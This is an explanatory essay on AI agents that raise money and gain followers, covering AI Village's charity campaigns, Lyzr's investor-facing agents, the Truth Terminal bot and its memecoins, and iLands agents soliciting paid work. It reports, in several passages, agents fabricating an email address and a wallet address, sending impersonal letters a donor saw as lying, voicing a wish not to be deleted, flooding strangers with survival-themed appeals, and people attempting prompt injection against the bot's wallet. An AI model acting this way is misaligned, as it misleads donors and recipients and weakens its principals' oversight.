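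The campaign raised $510 from 17 donors. Five days in, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had raised $115 from three supporters. Readers there seem to have downvoted the agent's updates. In *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed* (gemini-3-1-pro), the same agent celebrated reaching $235 and passing $232, which it took to be the previous year's total. The agents had seen that figure on one of the old pages, but on April 14 an organiser told them that the previous year's total was actually $1,984.

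The agents produced much more material than their predecessors had. According to AI Digest's model-written summary of the campaign, they made a 29-page website, two videos, two games and a poem that was to unlock at $500. But they had trouble getting people to look at any of it. The main explanation in *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) is that fewer humans were excited enough to follow along. The organisers had closed the village chat to viewers, so nobody could prod or help the agents there, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter.

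The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, continuing to post on the social networks for agents where they had spent the previous week. One of these networks, a blogging site called ClawPrint, had 37 writers and 187,460 comments, all but 190 of them written by Claude Opus.

Appeals to other AI agents brought in little money, as Bourdieu's account of networks would predict, because most agents have none to give. They could help only by passing the appeal on, which is why gemini-3-1-pro asked fellow agents to keep "telling your humans to donate". For an appeal to succeed, an agent had to raise the subject and a human had to agree to donate.

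The agents also had fewer places to reach people directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro complained in another post that large parts of the internet were closed to AI agents. Midway through the campaign, the organisers added a tool for requesting approval before contacting strangers. A bug lost the first day's requests, and approvals were slow after that. Such a tool lets the principal decide which strangers its agent contacts, but it slows the agent down.

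A few humans took part. The most active of them, who used the name Minuteandone, suggested making a game, reported broken links and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also complained about a program on the website that generated thank-you letters, saying that the letters weren't personal and didn't come from the agents, so using it "feels kinda like your lying".

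### Why the drop doesn't show that newer models raise less money

The two campaigns had the same goal, and the organisers planned a similar number of working hours for each, but many other things changed between them.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 17 and 9 on two pages | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
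| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Twitter followers | Hundreds (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Barely 10 (GPT-5.4) |
| Main audience | Humans watching the agents | Other AI agents |

The drop in donations came at least partly from smaller gifts. If nobody gave to both charities in 2025, the number of donors fell by 35% and the average gift fell by 61%. If all nine supporters of the Malaria Consortium also gave to Helen Keller International, 17 people gave in each year, and the entire drop came from smaller gifts. Loss of excitement could explain both the smaller gifts and any fall in the number of donors, but so could chance, because one generous donor makes a big difference in such a small group. For example, if one person gave $500 in 2025, the other 25 supporters gave an average of $59.

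Even if the chat had been the only change, there would still be just one campaign of each kind. Nobody can repeat the first fundraiser run by AI agents, because by the second one people have already seen it. Tekofsky makes this point and compares the project to anthropology in a real village. To measure the chat's effect, the organisers would need to run several groups of agents at once and open the chat to viewers for a random half. An experiment comparing AI with professional canvassers gives much better evidence on the separate question of whether AI can persuade people to donate at all.

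### Whom the donors trusted

Donors in both years may have trusted the agents, AI Digest or the charities. When AI Digest replaced the agents, it risked losing only the donors who had trusted those agents.

Donors didn't need to trust the agents with money, because JustGiving and Every.org pass donations on to the charity. They also didn't have to rely on the agents' judgment of charities, because GiveWell, a well-known charity evaluator, had recommended both programmes in the 2025 campaign, and Doctors Without Borders is famous. Some donors may have planned to give to these charities anyway, in which case the agents only influenced which page they used.

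AI Digest's reputation probably helped too. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest and linked to the organisation's website, so readers could check that the campaign was real without relying only on an AI's claims.

Donations fell by three quarters between the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, and interest in the agents explains this better than trust in AI Digest or the charities. AI Digest ran both campaigns, and all three charities had good reputations. Many of the 2025 donors had watched the agents work and could talk to them, but the 2026 donors couldn't talk to them in the village chat. People probably relied on the charities and donation websites to use the money properly, and gave because they enjoyed watching the agents. If so, the gifts were more like tips for a performance than a sign that donors trusted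 the agents to be honest.

A few people seem to have had more of a relationship with the agents than that. Minuteandone minded that the thank-you letters weren't really from the agents, which would hardly matter to someone who cared only about Doctors Without Borders. One of the last donors had earlier helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two people are too few for an estimate, but their behaviour suggests that some supporters might notice, and mind, if a different agent took over.

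AI Digest could measure this with a variation on the donor trial suggested earlier. Each past donor would get the same appeal from the agent they knew, a new agent or AI Digest's staff. If all three versions raised about the same amount, the agents' names would have added little to the appeal.

### What happened to the followers between the campaigns

The hundreds of followers from 2025 don't seem to have helped the 2026 campaign. According to AI Digest, both Twitter accounts the agents used were suspended or inaccessible by the last day of the first campaign. It is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever got its account back. GPT-5.4 had about ten followers a year later, which suggests that it didn't inherit the old audience.

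Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in the village for other projects and retired on February 18, 2026, six weeks before the second campaign began. It spent its last days preparing a handover, which included guides to working with other agents, lists of technical workarounds, code repositories and a template for future retirements. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes the handover in detail but mentions no followers, donors or passwords in it. The handover described there also doesn't include the agent's contact with the president of the National Parents Union, who had replied in an earlier project when the agent sent guides for student parents to 16 organisations.

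The agent documented methods that a newer model could easily have worked out for itself, but left out its relationships, which the newer model had no way to recreate. A departing human fundraiser would probably have introduced the successor to the most important donors before writing down any procedures. The new agents even got the wrong figure for the amount raised in 2025, though AI Digest had published the correct one.

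There is no record of how many people gave in both years, so nobody can calculate how much of the donors' support AI Digest retained. Retention was at most 26%, if all of the $510 came from people who had also given in 2025, and far lower if most of it came from new donors. This is a poor guide to what a principal could keep if it tried, because AI Digest wanted to observe what the agents would do and had no particular reason to preserve a donor base. A more informative test would be for a charity to recover the old account, put a new agent in charge of it under the same name, and count how many followers still responded.

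The agent could take even less with it, because it had no donor list, its Twitter account was unavailable by the end of the campaign, and it had no other employer to go to. Both AI Digest and the agent therefore lost most of what the first campaign had built, except for any goodwill donors still felt towards the AI Village as a whole.

### Lyzr's Agent Sam and SivaClaw

Lyzr used its agents to seek much larger sums from professional investors. Siva Surendira and Anirudh Narayan founded the company in 2023, and in July 2025 it began a Series A, a startup's first major investment round, with an agent called Agent Sam. In a press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *Lyzr Flips the Script on Funding* (2025), Lyzr invited investors to talk to Sam directly and promised that it could answer questions about finances and explain product decisions. In *We’ve raised $8M Series A to bring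 Agentic Operating System to Enterprises*, the company claimed to have replaced its pitch deck with an AI agent.

Narayan later said that Sam had cut a typical one-month fundraising cycle to two weeks. Those two weeks can hardly cover the whole process, since the press release announcing that Sam was already talking to investors came out on July 10 and Inc. Russia dates the $8 million round to October. Legal work and a delayed announcement could account for part of the gap.

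Lyzr raised another $14.5 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $250 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture, which led the round, had also invested in the Series A, so at least one major investor already knew the company and its founders.

Lyzr built a new agent called SivaClaw for its next round, a $100 million Series B. The company says that SivaClaw dealt with more than 130 investors, drafted investment memos and drew $400 million of interest. Lyzr hasn't published evidence that would let anyone check these numbers. Interest is also not a commitment, since an investor who asks for more information can still decline to invest.

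Ellison (2026), in *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million*, describes how the agent worked, though the byline itself appears to belong to an AI writer. SivaClaw ran on Anthropic's Claude and had three layers:

- **Instructions** set its identity, its tone and the limits on what it could do.
- **A searchable database** held the company's pitch decks, data rooms and answers to common questions.
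- **Live connections** gave it current figures from Lyzr's payment system, its customer records and its register of shareholders.

The agent also tracked which slides investors spent the most time on, so the founders could adjust their pitch. Lyzr estimates that the agent saved 180 hours of repetitive questions and answers, or less than an hour and a half for each of the 130 investors. That is useful, but it is a small part of the work of winning an investment of several million dollars.

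Surendira and Narayan handled the closing conversations themselves. Lyzr is open about this. A LinkedIn post quoted in *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B* (Chowdhry, 2026) states that people, not SivaClaw, closed the round.

### Whether the round closed

Chowdhry's article, dated July 11, 2026, reports that the round had closed, but other accounts from that month disagree. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of July 9, describes the round as still under way. In The Next Web's *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round*, Lyzr itself calls the round on track rather than closed, and no lead investor has confirmed the amount or the valuation. Inc. Russia also reports that the round had not officially closed, and Ellison's article, still online on July 30, describes it as on track.

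The reports that the round was still open are more convincing because they give specific reasons for doubt, such as the missing lead investor. Chowdhry appears to rely on Lyzr's post, which refers to closing the round in the past tense. Lyzr may have completed the deal since then, but until a named investor confirms it, the $100 million is better read as the amount Lyzr was seeking than as money its agent helped to raise.

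### Whether investors had a relationship with the agent

The investors' relationship seems to have been almost entirely with Lyzr and its founders. Lyzr owned the agent, controlled its access to company systems and kept the investor records. If it had switched SivaClaw off halfway through the round, Surendira could have checked the records for what each investor had asked and phoned them himself. This would have delayed the round, but he probably would have lost few investors.

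The agent's name doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Lyzr switched from Agent Sam to SivaClaw between rounds without any reported objection from investors. The Next Web even credits Agent Sam with the work on the Series B, a mix-up that changes little about the story. The new name also seems to borrow the first name of Lyzr's founder and chief executive, Siva Surendira, so an investor who remembers the agent is reminded of him.

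SivaClaw was a broker in Burt's sense because it stood between 130 investors, who mostly didn't talk to each other, and a company they wanted to know about. But it passed what it learned to the founders, so the benefit of that position went to Lyzr.

But the arrangement gives Lyzr considerable influence over what investors hear. Ellison quotes an objection from Jeff Barnes, who runs an investors' network. Barnes says that due diligence, the checking investors do before committing money, has to be independent, and that a company's own AI shouldn't be their main source of facts about it. The investment memos make his concern more pressing, because a memo sets out the case for backing a startup and an investor's own staff normally write it. An investor who trusts SivaClaw's answers is trusting Lyzr, which chose the documents and wrote the instructions.

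The agent itself could earn some goodwill, since an investor who found SivaClaw quick and accurate might be happy to deal with it again when another company uses it. According to Inc. Russia, Chowdhry expects Lyzr to sell the agent to other businesses, and Surendira plans to publish its source code. If Lyzr sells the agent, its good name helps Lyzr as a supplier. Once the code is public, anyone can run a copy, and an investor won't be able to tell from the name alone whose interests a copy serves or whether its figures are right.

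### Agents with their own names and agents that speak for a company

The AI Village agents drew attention because people could follow them as characters. Viewers knew which agent made the mosquito jokes and which one kept falling asleep, and some viewers donated. Lyzr's agents also brought it press coverage, but the founders themselves handled the conversations that determined whether anyone invested.

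As a result, AI Digest had much more to lose than Lyzr when it replaced an agent. Its audience was interested in particular agents, and little of that audience was left when its second campaign started. Lyzr went from Sam to SivaClaw and, if its figures are right, talked to more than four times as many investors as before. Ellison puts the number for the Series A at just over 30. The company's growth between the rounds probably explains most of the increase, but the change of agent didn't prevent it.

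The names do not explain all of this. Investors have strong reasons to deal with a founder because they may have to work with that person for ten years, while someone who gives $30 to charity may never think about the organiser again. Lyzr also kept careful records, whereas AI Digest's agents invented an email address. A charity that named its agent but kept its own donor list might retain far more than AI Digest did.

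No agent in either case ended up with contacts or followers it could have used against its principal's wishes, and none kept the money it raised. The donation websites paid the charities, and any investment goes to Lyzr. An agent is in a stronger position when supporters give money to the agent itself, as happened when the chatbot Truth Terminal received a $50,000 grant.

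## Truth Terminal: a chatbot that gained followers and money on X

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that has posted on X as @truth_terminal since June 2024. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer from New Zealand, built and runs it. Unlike the AI Village agents, which raised money for charities, Truth Terminal asked for money for its own upkeep and for Ayrey. Strangers later sent it cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars on paper. It is harder to say who holds the proceeds in this case, because the bot, Ayrey and many traders all helped produce them.

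### From the Infinite Backrooms to a $50,000 grant

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other with no human taking part. The experiment, called the Infinite Backrooms, produced more than 9,000 conversations, according to *Truth Terminal*, a profile on Solana Compass, a website about the Solana cryptocurrency network. The two copies invented a joke religion around Goatse, an old internet shock image, and Ayrey wrote a paper about it.

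He then fine-tuned a Llama model, one of a family that Meta lets anyone download, by continuing its training on material he chose, including the chat logs, the paper, his brainstorming sessions and his journal. Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that about 500 megabytes was enough for the model to absorb his view of the world.

The account started posting in June. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, notes that Ayrey joined a thread there on June 17 but didn't reveal that he was the bot's creator until mid-July. The Information, a technology news site, reports that the bot had a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it that summer and began joking with it publicly.

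Truth Terminal posted that it and Marc Andreessen were discussing whether he might buy the bot and release it. Andreessen asked whether a grant would work instead. According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, the bot replied by listing a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin, then worth $50,000, on July 9, the date given in Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

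If MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article from Argentina, is right, the payment nearly went wrong because the bot made up a bitcoin address, just as Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address for its donors. Ayrey had to create a real wallet and correct the post. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* adds that Conor Grogan of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through several other wallets, and he couldn't tell whether the bot had any access to it.

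### A stranger launches GOAT

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value depends largely on the popularity of a joke. In July, Truth Terminal had pitched Andreessen a memecoin that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users then began "farming" replies from the bot, hoping to qualify. In August, Ayrey hinted at launching something similar.

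On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's Goatse posts with a link to a new token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). Someone had created it on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a memecoin. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot created the token. Andreessen says he had no part in it and owns none.

Truth Terminal soon endorsed the token by name. The Information says Ayrey did not prompt this, whereas Squiffs writes that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. Both can be true, since hundreds of traders were prompting the bot. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a scholarly article, also says that an anonymous user created the coin and the bot endorsed it afterwards.

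Lazar (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that a user on X then invited the bot to post a Solana wallet address so people could send it some of the new coin. The bot replied with one, and many holders sent tokens. By October 25 the wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT.

| Date | Followers | Market value of GOAT | Truth Terminal's Solana wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
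| Before Andreessen's interest, mid-2024 | A few dozen | – | – |
| October 10, 2024 | – | $4,000 at launch | – |
| October 15 | – | $225 million | About $300,000, by a sceptic's count |
| October 16 | 63,400 | Over $250 million | Just under $500,000 |
| October 20 | – | About $520 million | About $1 million in GOAT |
| October 25 | – | About $700 million | About $1.35 million in GOAT |
| About January 2025 | – | – | $40 million |

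The last two market values are the token's price multiplied by a supply of roughly one billion. The January figure comes from a secondary source, Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, which dates it six months after the grant and also reports that Truth Terminal had more than 200,000 followers at some later, unstated date. When GOAT's market value passed $1 billion, each token was worth about $1, so 1.93 million tokens were worth about $2 million. Unless people sent far more GOAT, most of the wallet's $40 million must have come from other gifts.

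Fartcoin was probably a large part of it. In an Infinite Backrooms conversation, Truth Terminal had listed ideas for raising money and picked that name as its favourite. Unknown traders found the conversation and launched the coin.

### Market value, holdings and what the wallet could have sold

When the story went viral in mid-October, a widely shared post credited the bot with creating a cryptocurrency worth $150 million, and some readers thought the bot itself had that much money. Truth Terminal held about 0.2% of all GOAT, or roughly $2 for every $1,000 of the token's market value. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, so it doesn't measure how much money people have paid in or could take out.

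Even the $2 is generous, because selling pushes the price down. Many memecoins trade against an automated pool that holds some of the token and some other currency, and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant:

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = constant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool holds 10 million GOAT and $5 million, which makes the price $0.50. The wallet's 1.93 million tokens are then worth $965,000 on paper. If Ayrey sells them all, the pool ends up with 11.93 million tokens and about $4.19 million, so he receives about $809,000, or 16% less. The sale also lowers the price by 30% for everyone else. In a pool a tenth of that size, the same sale would bring in about $329,000.

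On October 25, Lazar thought enough people were trading GOAT for the bot to sell a good part of its holdings without moving the price. But the bot's reputation supported the price of the tokens people had given it, and anyone can watch a wallet on a public blockchain. Holders who bought because the bot liked the coin would have reason to sell if they saw the bot selling.

Ayrey seems to have taken this into account. He sold the wallet's Fartcoin through a private deal in January 2025. *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* (Jakobson) reports that he required the buyer to hold the tokens responsibly. Solana Compass describes the rest of the wallet as almost entirely memecoins from fans and notes that its value has since fallen substantially.

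### How a post gets onto the account

Squiffs introduces Truth Terminal as a profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". Ayrey's own description gives himself a good deal more to do. Pieced together from his statements and from Lazar's account, the process in 2024 ran roughly as follows:

1. A program shows the model a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages.
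2. The model writes possible continuations. Because a language model picks each word partly at random, the same starting point can lead to many different texts, which Ayrey calls branches.
3. Ayrey looks through branches, selects one, has the model continue from there and repeats this until he finds something novel.
4. He filters out racism, though not sexual content, and decides which posts the bot replies to.
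5. The post appears, people respond, and some of their responses enter the stream that the model sees next.

Sources disagree about how much Truth Terminal posts without Ayrey's approval. Ayrey said in October 2024 that he had the log-ins but didn't write posts, and that he had deleted only two, both with the Goatse image. The deletions suggest that nobody had approved those posts beforehand. According to Solana Compass, which describes a later period, he approves everything that goes out. Perhaps he let original posts through at first and chose only the replies, then became stricter once a single post could move a market.

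Choosing among outputs gives a person a lot of control, but the control has a limit. Suppose the model writes eight independent candidates and each has a probability p of promoting a coin. The chance that at least one of them doesn't is:

1 − p⁸

If half of the model's output promotes coins, Ayrey can find an alternative 99.6% of the time. If 90% does, he can find one only 57% of the time, and if all of it does, he never can. The model came close to that last case after GOAT took off, when Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". Since he could no longer get what he wanted by selecting, he proposed changing what the model read by rethinking how mentions of the account work.

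*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Modern agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy, the kind that AI researchers discuss. Blockchain developers care about execution autonomy, which an agent lacks if an administrator can shut down its server. Truth Terminal has some intelligence autonomy, because it comes up with text that Ayrey didn't write, but almost no execution autonomy. The survey adds that a crypto wallet doesn't give an agent either kind. Such wallets can automate payments without human approval, but Truth Terminal's payments require that approval.

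### How followers turned into money

Attention led to an endorsement, the endorsement led strangers to trade, and some of the traders sent gifts. Each step depended on both the persona and people.

| Step | What the persona supplied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Jokes that Andreessen liked | Andreessen's posts, which showed the account to a large audience |
| Grant | A public request for money | Andreessen's bitcoin and Ayrey's working wallet |
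| Token | The Goatse theme | A stranger's decision to launch a coin |
| Endorsement | The wording | Traders' questions, and Ayrey's decision not to stop it |
| Trading | A story to bet on | The traders' money |
| Gifts | A character to thank or to win over | The holders' tokens and Ayrey's upkeep of the account |

Andreessen mattered most at the start. Protos writes that the account quickly attracted AI enthusiasts after June, which is hard to reconcile with The Information's figure of a few dozen followers. Neither report suggests an audience close to the 63,400 followers the account had in October. In a conversation that Ettinger quotes, the bot claimed 8,500 followers after the grant. The number is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the bot had reportedly just invented a wallet address.

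Fi, another AI account on X, also had a coin launched in its honour shortly before GOAT, but the coin didn't take off. Fi's lack of a famous backer may not explain this, since Fi differed from Truth Terminal in other ways and most memecoins fail whatever their story. TURBO, a coin launched in May 2023 with the claim that an AI had designed it, was valued at $481 million when GOAT was still at $19 million. Traders were evidently willing to buy a coin with an AI story even when no chatbot with a following was promoting it.

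The persona seems to have been essential to the gifts. Traders couldn't thank the person who launched GOAT, who was anonymous, but Truth Terminal posted in its own voice and had a public wallet address. Gratitude probably wasn't the only motive. Someone who holds a coin also gains if its best-known promoter has a stake in it, and sending the bot a few tokens is a cheap way to give it one. The gift would make sense whether the sender thought the bot or Ayrey was choosing the posts.

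Ettinger quotes a sceptic who objected that the wallet's contents were not trading profits from the original grant, and that the AI had neither planned anything nor manipulated anyone. The sceptic is right that Truth Terminal didn't invest its way to a million dollars, since people gave it the later money. But its fame still produced that money, just as a human celebrity's fame does when they receive free shares for being famous. Whether the bot planned any of it doesn't change how much it influenced buyers, though it matters a great deal for predicting what the bot would do next.

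### Who controls the account, the model and the wallet

Ayrey controls nearly everything that a password or a contract can control.

| Asset | Who controls it | Limits on that control |
|---|---|---|
| X account | Ayrey, who has the log-ins | X can suspend it |
| Model | Ayrey, who can alter the code or end the project | He can't fully predict what it writes |
| Wallet | Ayrey and other members of a council, as of December 2024 | Selling could crash the tokens |
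| GOAT and Fartcoin | Whoever holds them | A post from the bot can move the price |

Meta has less power over this bot than the model suppliers had in the earlier cases. It released Llama for anyone to download, so it can't switch off Ayrey's copy the way Anthropic can retire a Claude model. Solana Compass's profile of the bot identifies the model as Llama 3.1, which came out in late July 2024, after the bot's first posts. Either the profile is wrong or Ayrey changed the model and the audience stayed.

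The council's approval protects the wallet from the bot's weaknesses. Many people have tried to get Truth Terminal to send them its funds through prompt injection, which means writing messages that trick a model into following the sender's instructions. Lazar points out that this is futile because the bot can act only through Ayrey. But that control also gives Ayrey a conflict of interest. He reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $875,000 on October 25, so he stood to gain from an endorsement that he could have deleted. The council's other members may restrain him when money leaves the bot's wallet, but they have no obvious say over posts that raise the price of his own tokens.

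In 2024 Ayrey wrote of giving the bot legal authority over its wallet, but Lazar doubted that this would persuade the American tax authorities. In early 2025 Ayrey set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to hold the wallets. In 2026 the project's official wiki still listed the bot's "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood for the bot as a long-term goal, so the collective is standing in for a bot that the law doesn't yet recognise as an owner.

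The collective's effect depends on what its rules require of the people in charge. If they must spend the money on art and research as they see fit, humans are in control. If they must carry out the bot's stated wishes, the law could oblige humans to follow the output of a language model. Someone would still have to decide which outputs count as its wishes, and because the model produces many branches from one question, that person would have most of the power.

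### The takeover of Ayrey's own account

On October 29, 2024, nineteen days after GOAT appeared, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake token called Infinite Backrooms. *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024) reports that the token reached a market value of $25 million before falling 98%, and that the attackers made $600,000. Thuo, writing the same day, attributes the takeover to a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a mobile carrier to move the victim's phone number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's security codes. Later accounts don't confirm that explanation.

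The attackers never got into Truth Terminal's account or wallets, according to Solana Compass, but Ayrey's team moved the funds to new wallets. The theft shows that some of the trust people had in the bot extended to its maker. A coin promoted from his account attracted buyers within hours, although he had built his audience by running a character rather than recommending investments.

Someone who steals an account's password can briefly exploit its followers' trust, even though no contract could transfer that trust. The buyers believed they were following Ayrey, and by the time they learned otherwise, the attackers had taken their money and the token was nearly worthless. Anyone who appoints an agent to build a following faces the same risk, even if a human must approve payments. Human approval protected the bot's funds from people who could write a cunning message, but it didn't protect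 Ayrey's own account from the attackers, who may have got in by deceiving a phone company.

### Whether the bot persuaded its maker

Ayrey says that the bot influenced him too. On October 21, the day after its tokens passed $1 million in value, he posted a summary of the project, which IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, reproduces. In one line, he describes a misaligned language model that "persuades human" to build up its capabilities by giving it an X account and tools. He also told Agnew that "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" had led him to act on its behalf.

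If he means this literally, the table of who controls what is accurate but doesn't show that the human who holds all the passwords uses them to do what the bot asks. Lazar also describes Ayrey as the agent's agent, who consults the bot and then acts for it. In October Ayrey was also planning to let the bot see its wallet balance and act on it. A penalty on influence that survives revocation, like the one sketched in the first section, wouldn't apply to such a bot, because Ayrey could end the project at any moment, even though he had become less likely to do so.

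There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. Ayrey had motives of his own, including the tokens and the attention the project brought to his research. He had also trained the model on his own journal. He told Agnew that when he first ran it, it began to talk like him and then said it didn't want him to delete it. In the same interview he warned that people who talk to chatbots don't realise they are speaking to "a mirror of sorts". He may well have been persuaded by an exaggerated version of himself, whose best lines he had picked out.

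One way to test the two explanations would be to have several people who have never met Ayrey each run the same model, choose among its branches and ask it how to spend the money. Similar plans would mean the model was supplying the direction, whereas plans that suited each tester would mean the person choosing was. A second group could vary the public replies fed to the model, because the traders may have had more influence than either the bot or Ayrey. Ayrey listed "audience reinforcement" among the forces that shaped the character, and the October episode supports this, since traders flooded the bot with talk of coins until it produced little else.

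That episode is better evidence of persuasion than anything Ayrey says about himself, and in it the crowd steered the bot.

### The case for calling it an artist's project

Protos gives the most skeptical account. It says Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey rather than to a machine, and that both men played up the bot's independence as a joke. Ayrey owned the bot, modified its code and was legally responsible for whatever it promoted. On this reading, Truth Terminal is a character, and its followers and funds belong to Ayrey as its author.

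Protos offers no evidence of what Andreessen knew, and Ayrey had not yet come forward publicly, or was only just doing so, when the grant arrived. But the bot's request had included a stipend for its creator, so Andreessen can't have thought that no human was involved. Protos is convincing on ownership and responsibility, because nothing in the record shows the bot moving money, changing its own code or preventing Ayrey from accessing an asset.

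The comparison with a ventriloquist works less well for the audience, because people who watch a ventriloquist already know who is talking. After GOAT's first peak, somebody spotted a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and concluded that a human was writing them. The price plummeted, then later recovered. The inference was wrong, since language models can misspell words, but the fall suggests that buyers bought GOAT partly because they believed an AI had written the posts. If Ayrey started writing the posts himself, he could keep the account, the wallet and the name, but they might lose much of their value as soon as anyone found out.

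## AI agents that sell services and collect debts

Truth Terminal's money came from people who liked its jokes or hoped to profit from them. Selling a service is harder because a customer has to want the work and trust the seller to do it. In September 2026, thousands of AI agents were looking for customers through iLands, a platform that the startup PawLogic had launched in late July.

### How iLands pushes its agents to look for work

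An iLands user describes a character in an app, and the platform turns it into an agent that runs without further instructions. The agent keeps its name, memories, earnings and relationships from one job to the next. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that thinking, writing messages and using tools cost tokens, the platform's own unit of account. An agent that runs out of tokens goes dormant but keeps its history and assets.

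The founder, Kaixin Tang, valued 1,000 tokens at roughly $1 of computing in a comment that Smith (2026) reproduced. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so without income they last 13 to 43 days. Staying awake therefore costs an agent about 23 cents a day, and a single $20 job would pay for about 87 days.

The network grew quickly. Tang's comment put the total at more than 27,000 agents, and the platform claimed over 81,000 by September 25. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, the company's home page, listed 77,508 active agents on October 23, fewer than the platform had claimed a month earlier. The count leaves out dormant agents, so some of the missing ones may have run out of tokens. By then 5,210 agents had posted, replied or edited a profile on X at least once, which indicates how many have access to an outside audience but not whether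 anyone follows them.

The agents run on models from several suppliers, including DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PawLogic, experience changes an agent's memory, skills and plans, but not its underlying model. An agent could therefore switch models and still remember its customers. PawLogic also plans to train models on the agents' records, so what one agent learns about its customers could eventually affect the behavior of many other agents.

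### The emails to journalists and academics

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in three days. One, from an agent named Leo Ashford, told him that a poem on his website repeated a myth about the 404 error message and offered to do similar research for him. The usual price was around $25. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, Koebler (2026) lists stranger offers, such as watching unsecured surveillance cameras and describing what happened, or explaining for a fee what an AI agent is.

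An agent called Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes its complaint: "My service listing has zero orders in 26 days." Yun added that every action drained its token budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture resembles a child of about eleven or twelve, which Tangermann thinks suggests that refusing to pay will get a child unplugged.

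Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that he later told Nature the figure was over 50. Nearly all the emails began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. He was a sensible person to ask, since someone who takes the interests of AI systems seriously is more likely to help one that is about to go dormant, but dozens of agents were asking him.

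Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This is plausible, because agents that run on a few models, with the same tools and the same shortage of tokens, will tend to find the same people and send them similar emails without being told to. But PawLogic created the shortage and let the agents send email.

Agents also have a financial incentive to send too many emails. If an agent uses 50 tokens (an invented figure) to find an address and write to it, and a sale brings in $20, the emails break even when one recipient in 400 buys something. The agent's budget doesn't cover the time the other 399 spend reading. Tang has added an unsubscribe link and says the company is considering limits on how often agents can write and checks on whether several are writing to the same person. The checks would help more, because an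 unsubscribe link works only after someone has received an email.

The agents also damage one another's reputations. Their emails to Smith all came from the same iLands domain, and he was angrier at iLands and Tang than at Leo Ashford. Any agent that writes later, however careful, will have to overcome the impression the careless agents left.

Adrian Barnett, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, refused an agent's request for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent had identified itself as an AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett declined because they were sensitive and he didn't know where they would end up. PawLogic's plan to train models on its agents' records suggests he was right to worry, since an agent can't guarantee what the company that stores its memory will do.

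### Who gets the money

Reports differ on who the agents work for. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) concludes that they are trying only to pay for their own tokens, not to make money for their creators. Koebler agrees that earnings can pay for tokens, but adds that the people running the agents could theoretically profit.

PawLogic's launch statement supports Tedium's account of how the system normally works. The client receives the finished work, while "the payment and experiential outcome stay with the agent". But the statement is publicity, not a contract, and an agent can't legally own money. When an agent's novel sells on Amazon, the proceeds go to the person or company that holds the Amazon account. The home page describes a rock band of seven agents as having seven owners. Earnings most likely go into the agent's balance first and pay its running costs. Most agents probably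 have no surplus after that, but any right to withdraw one would most likely belong to a human or a company.

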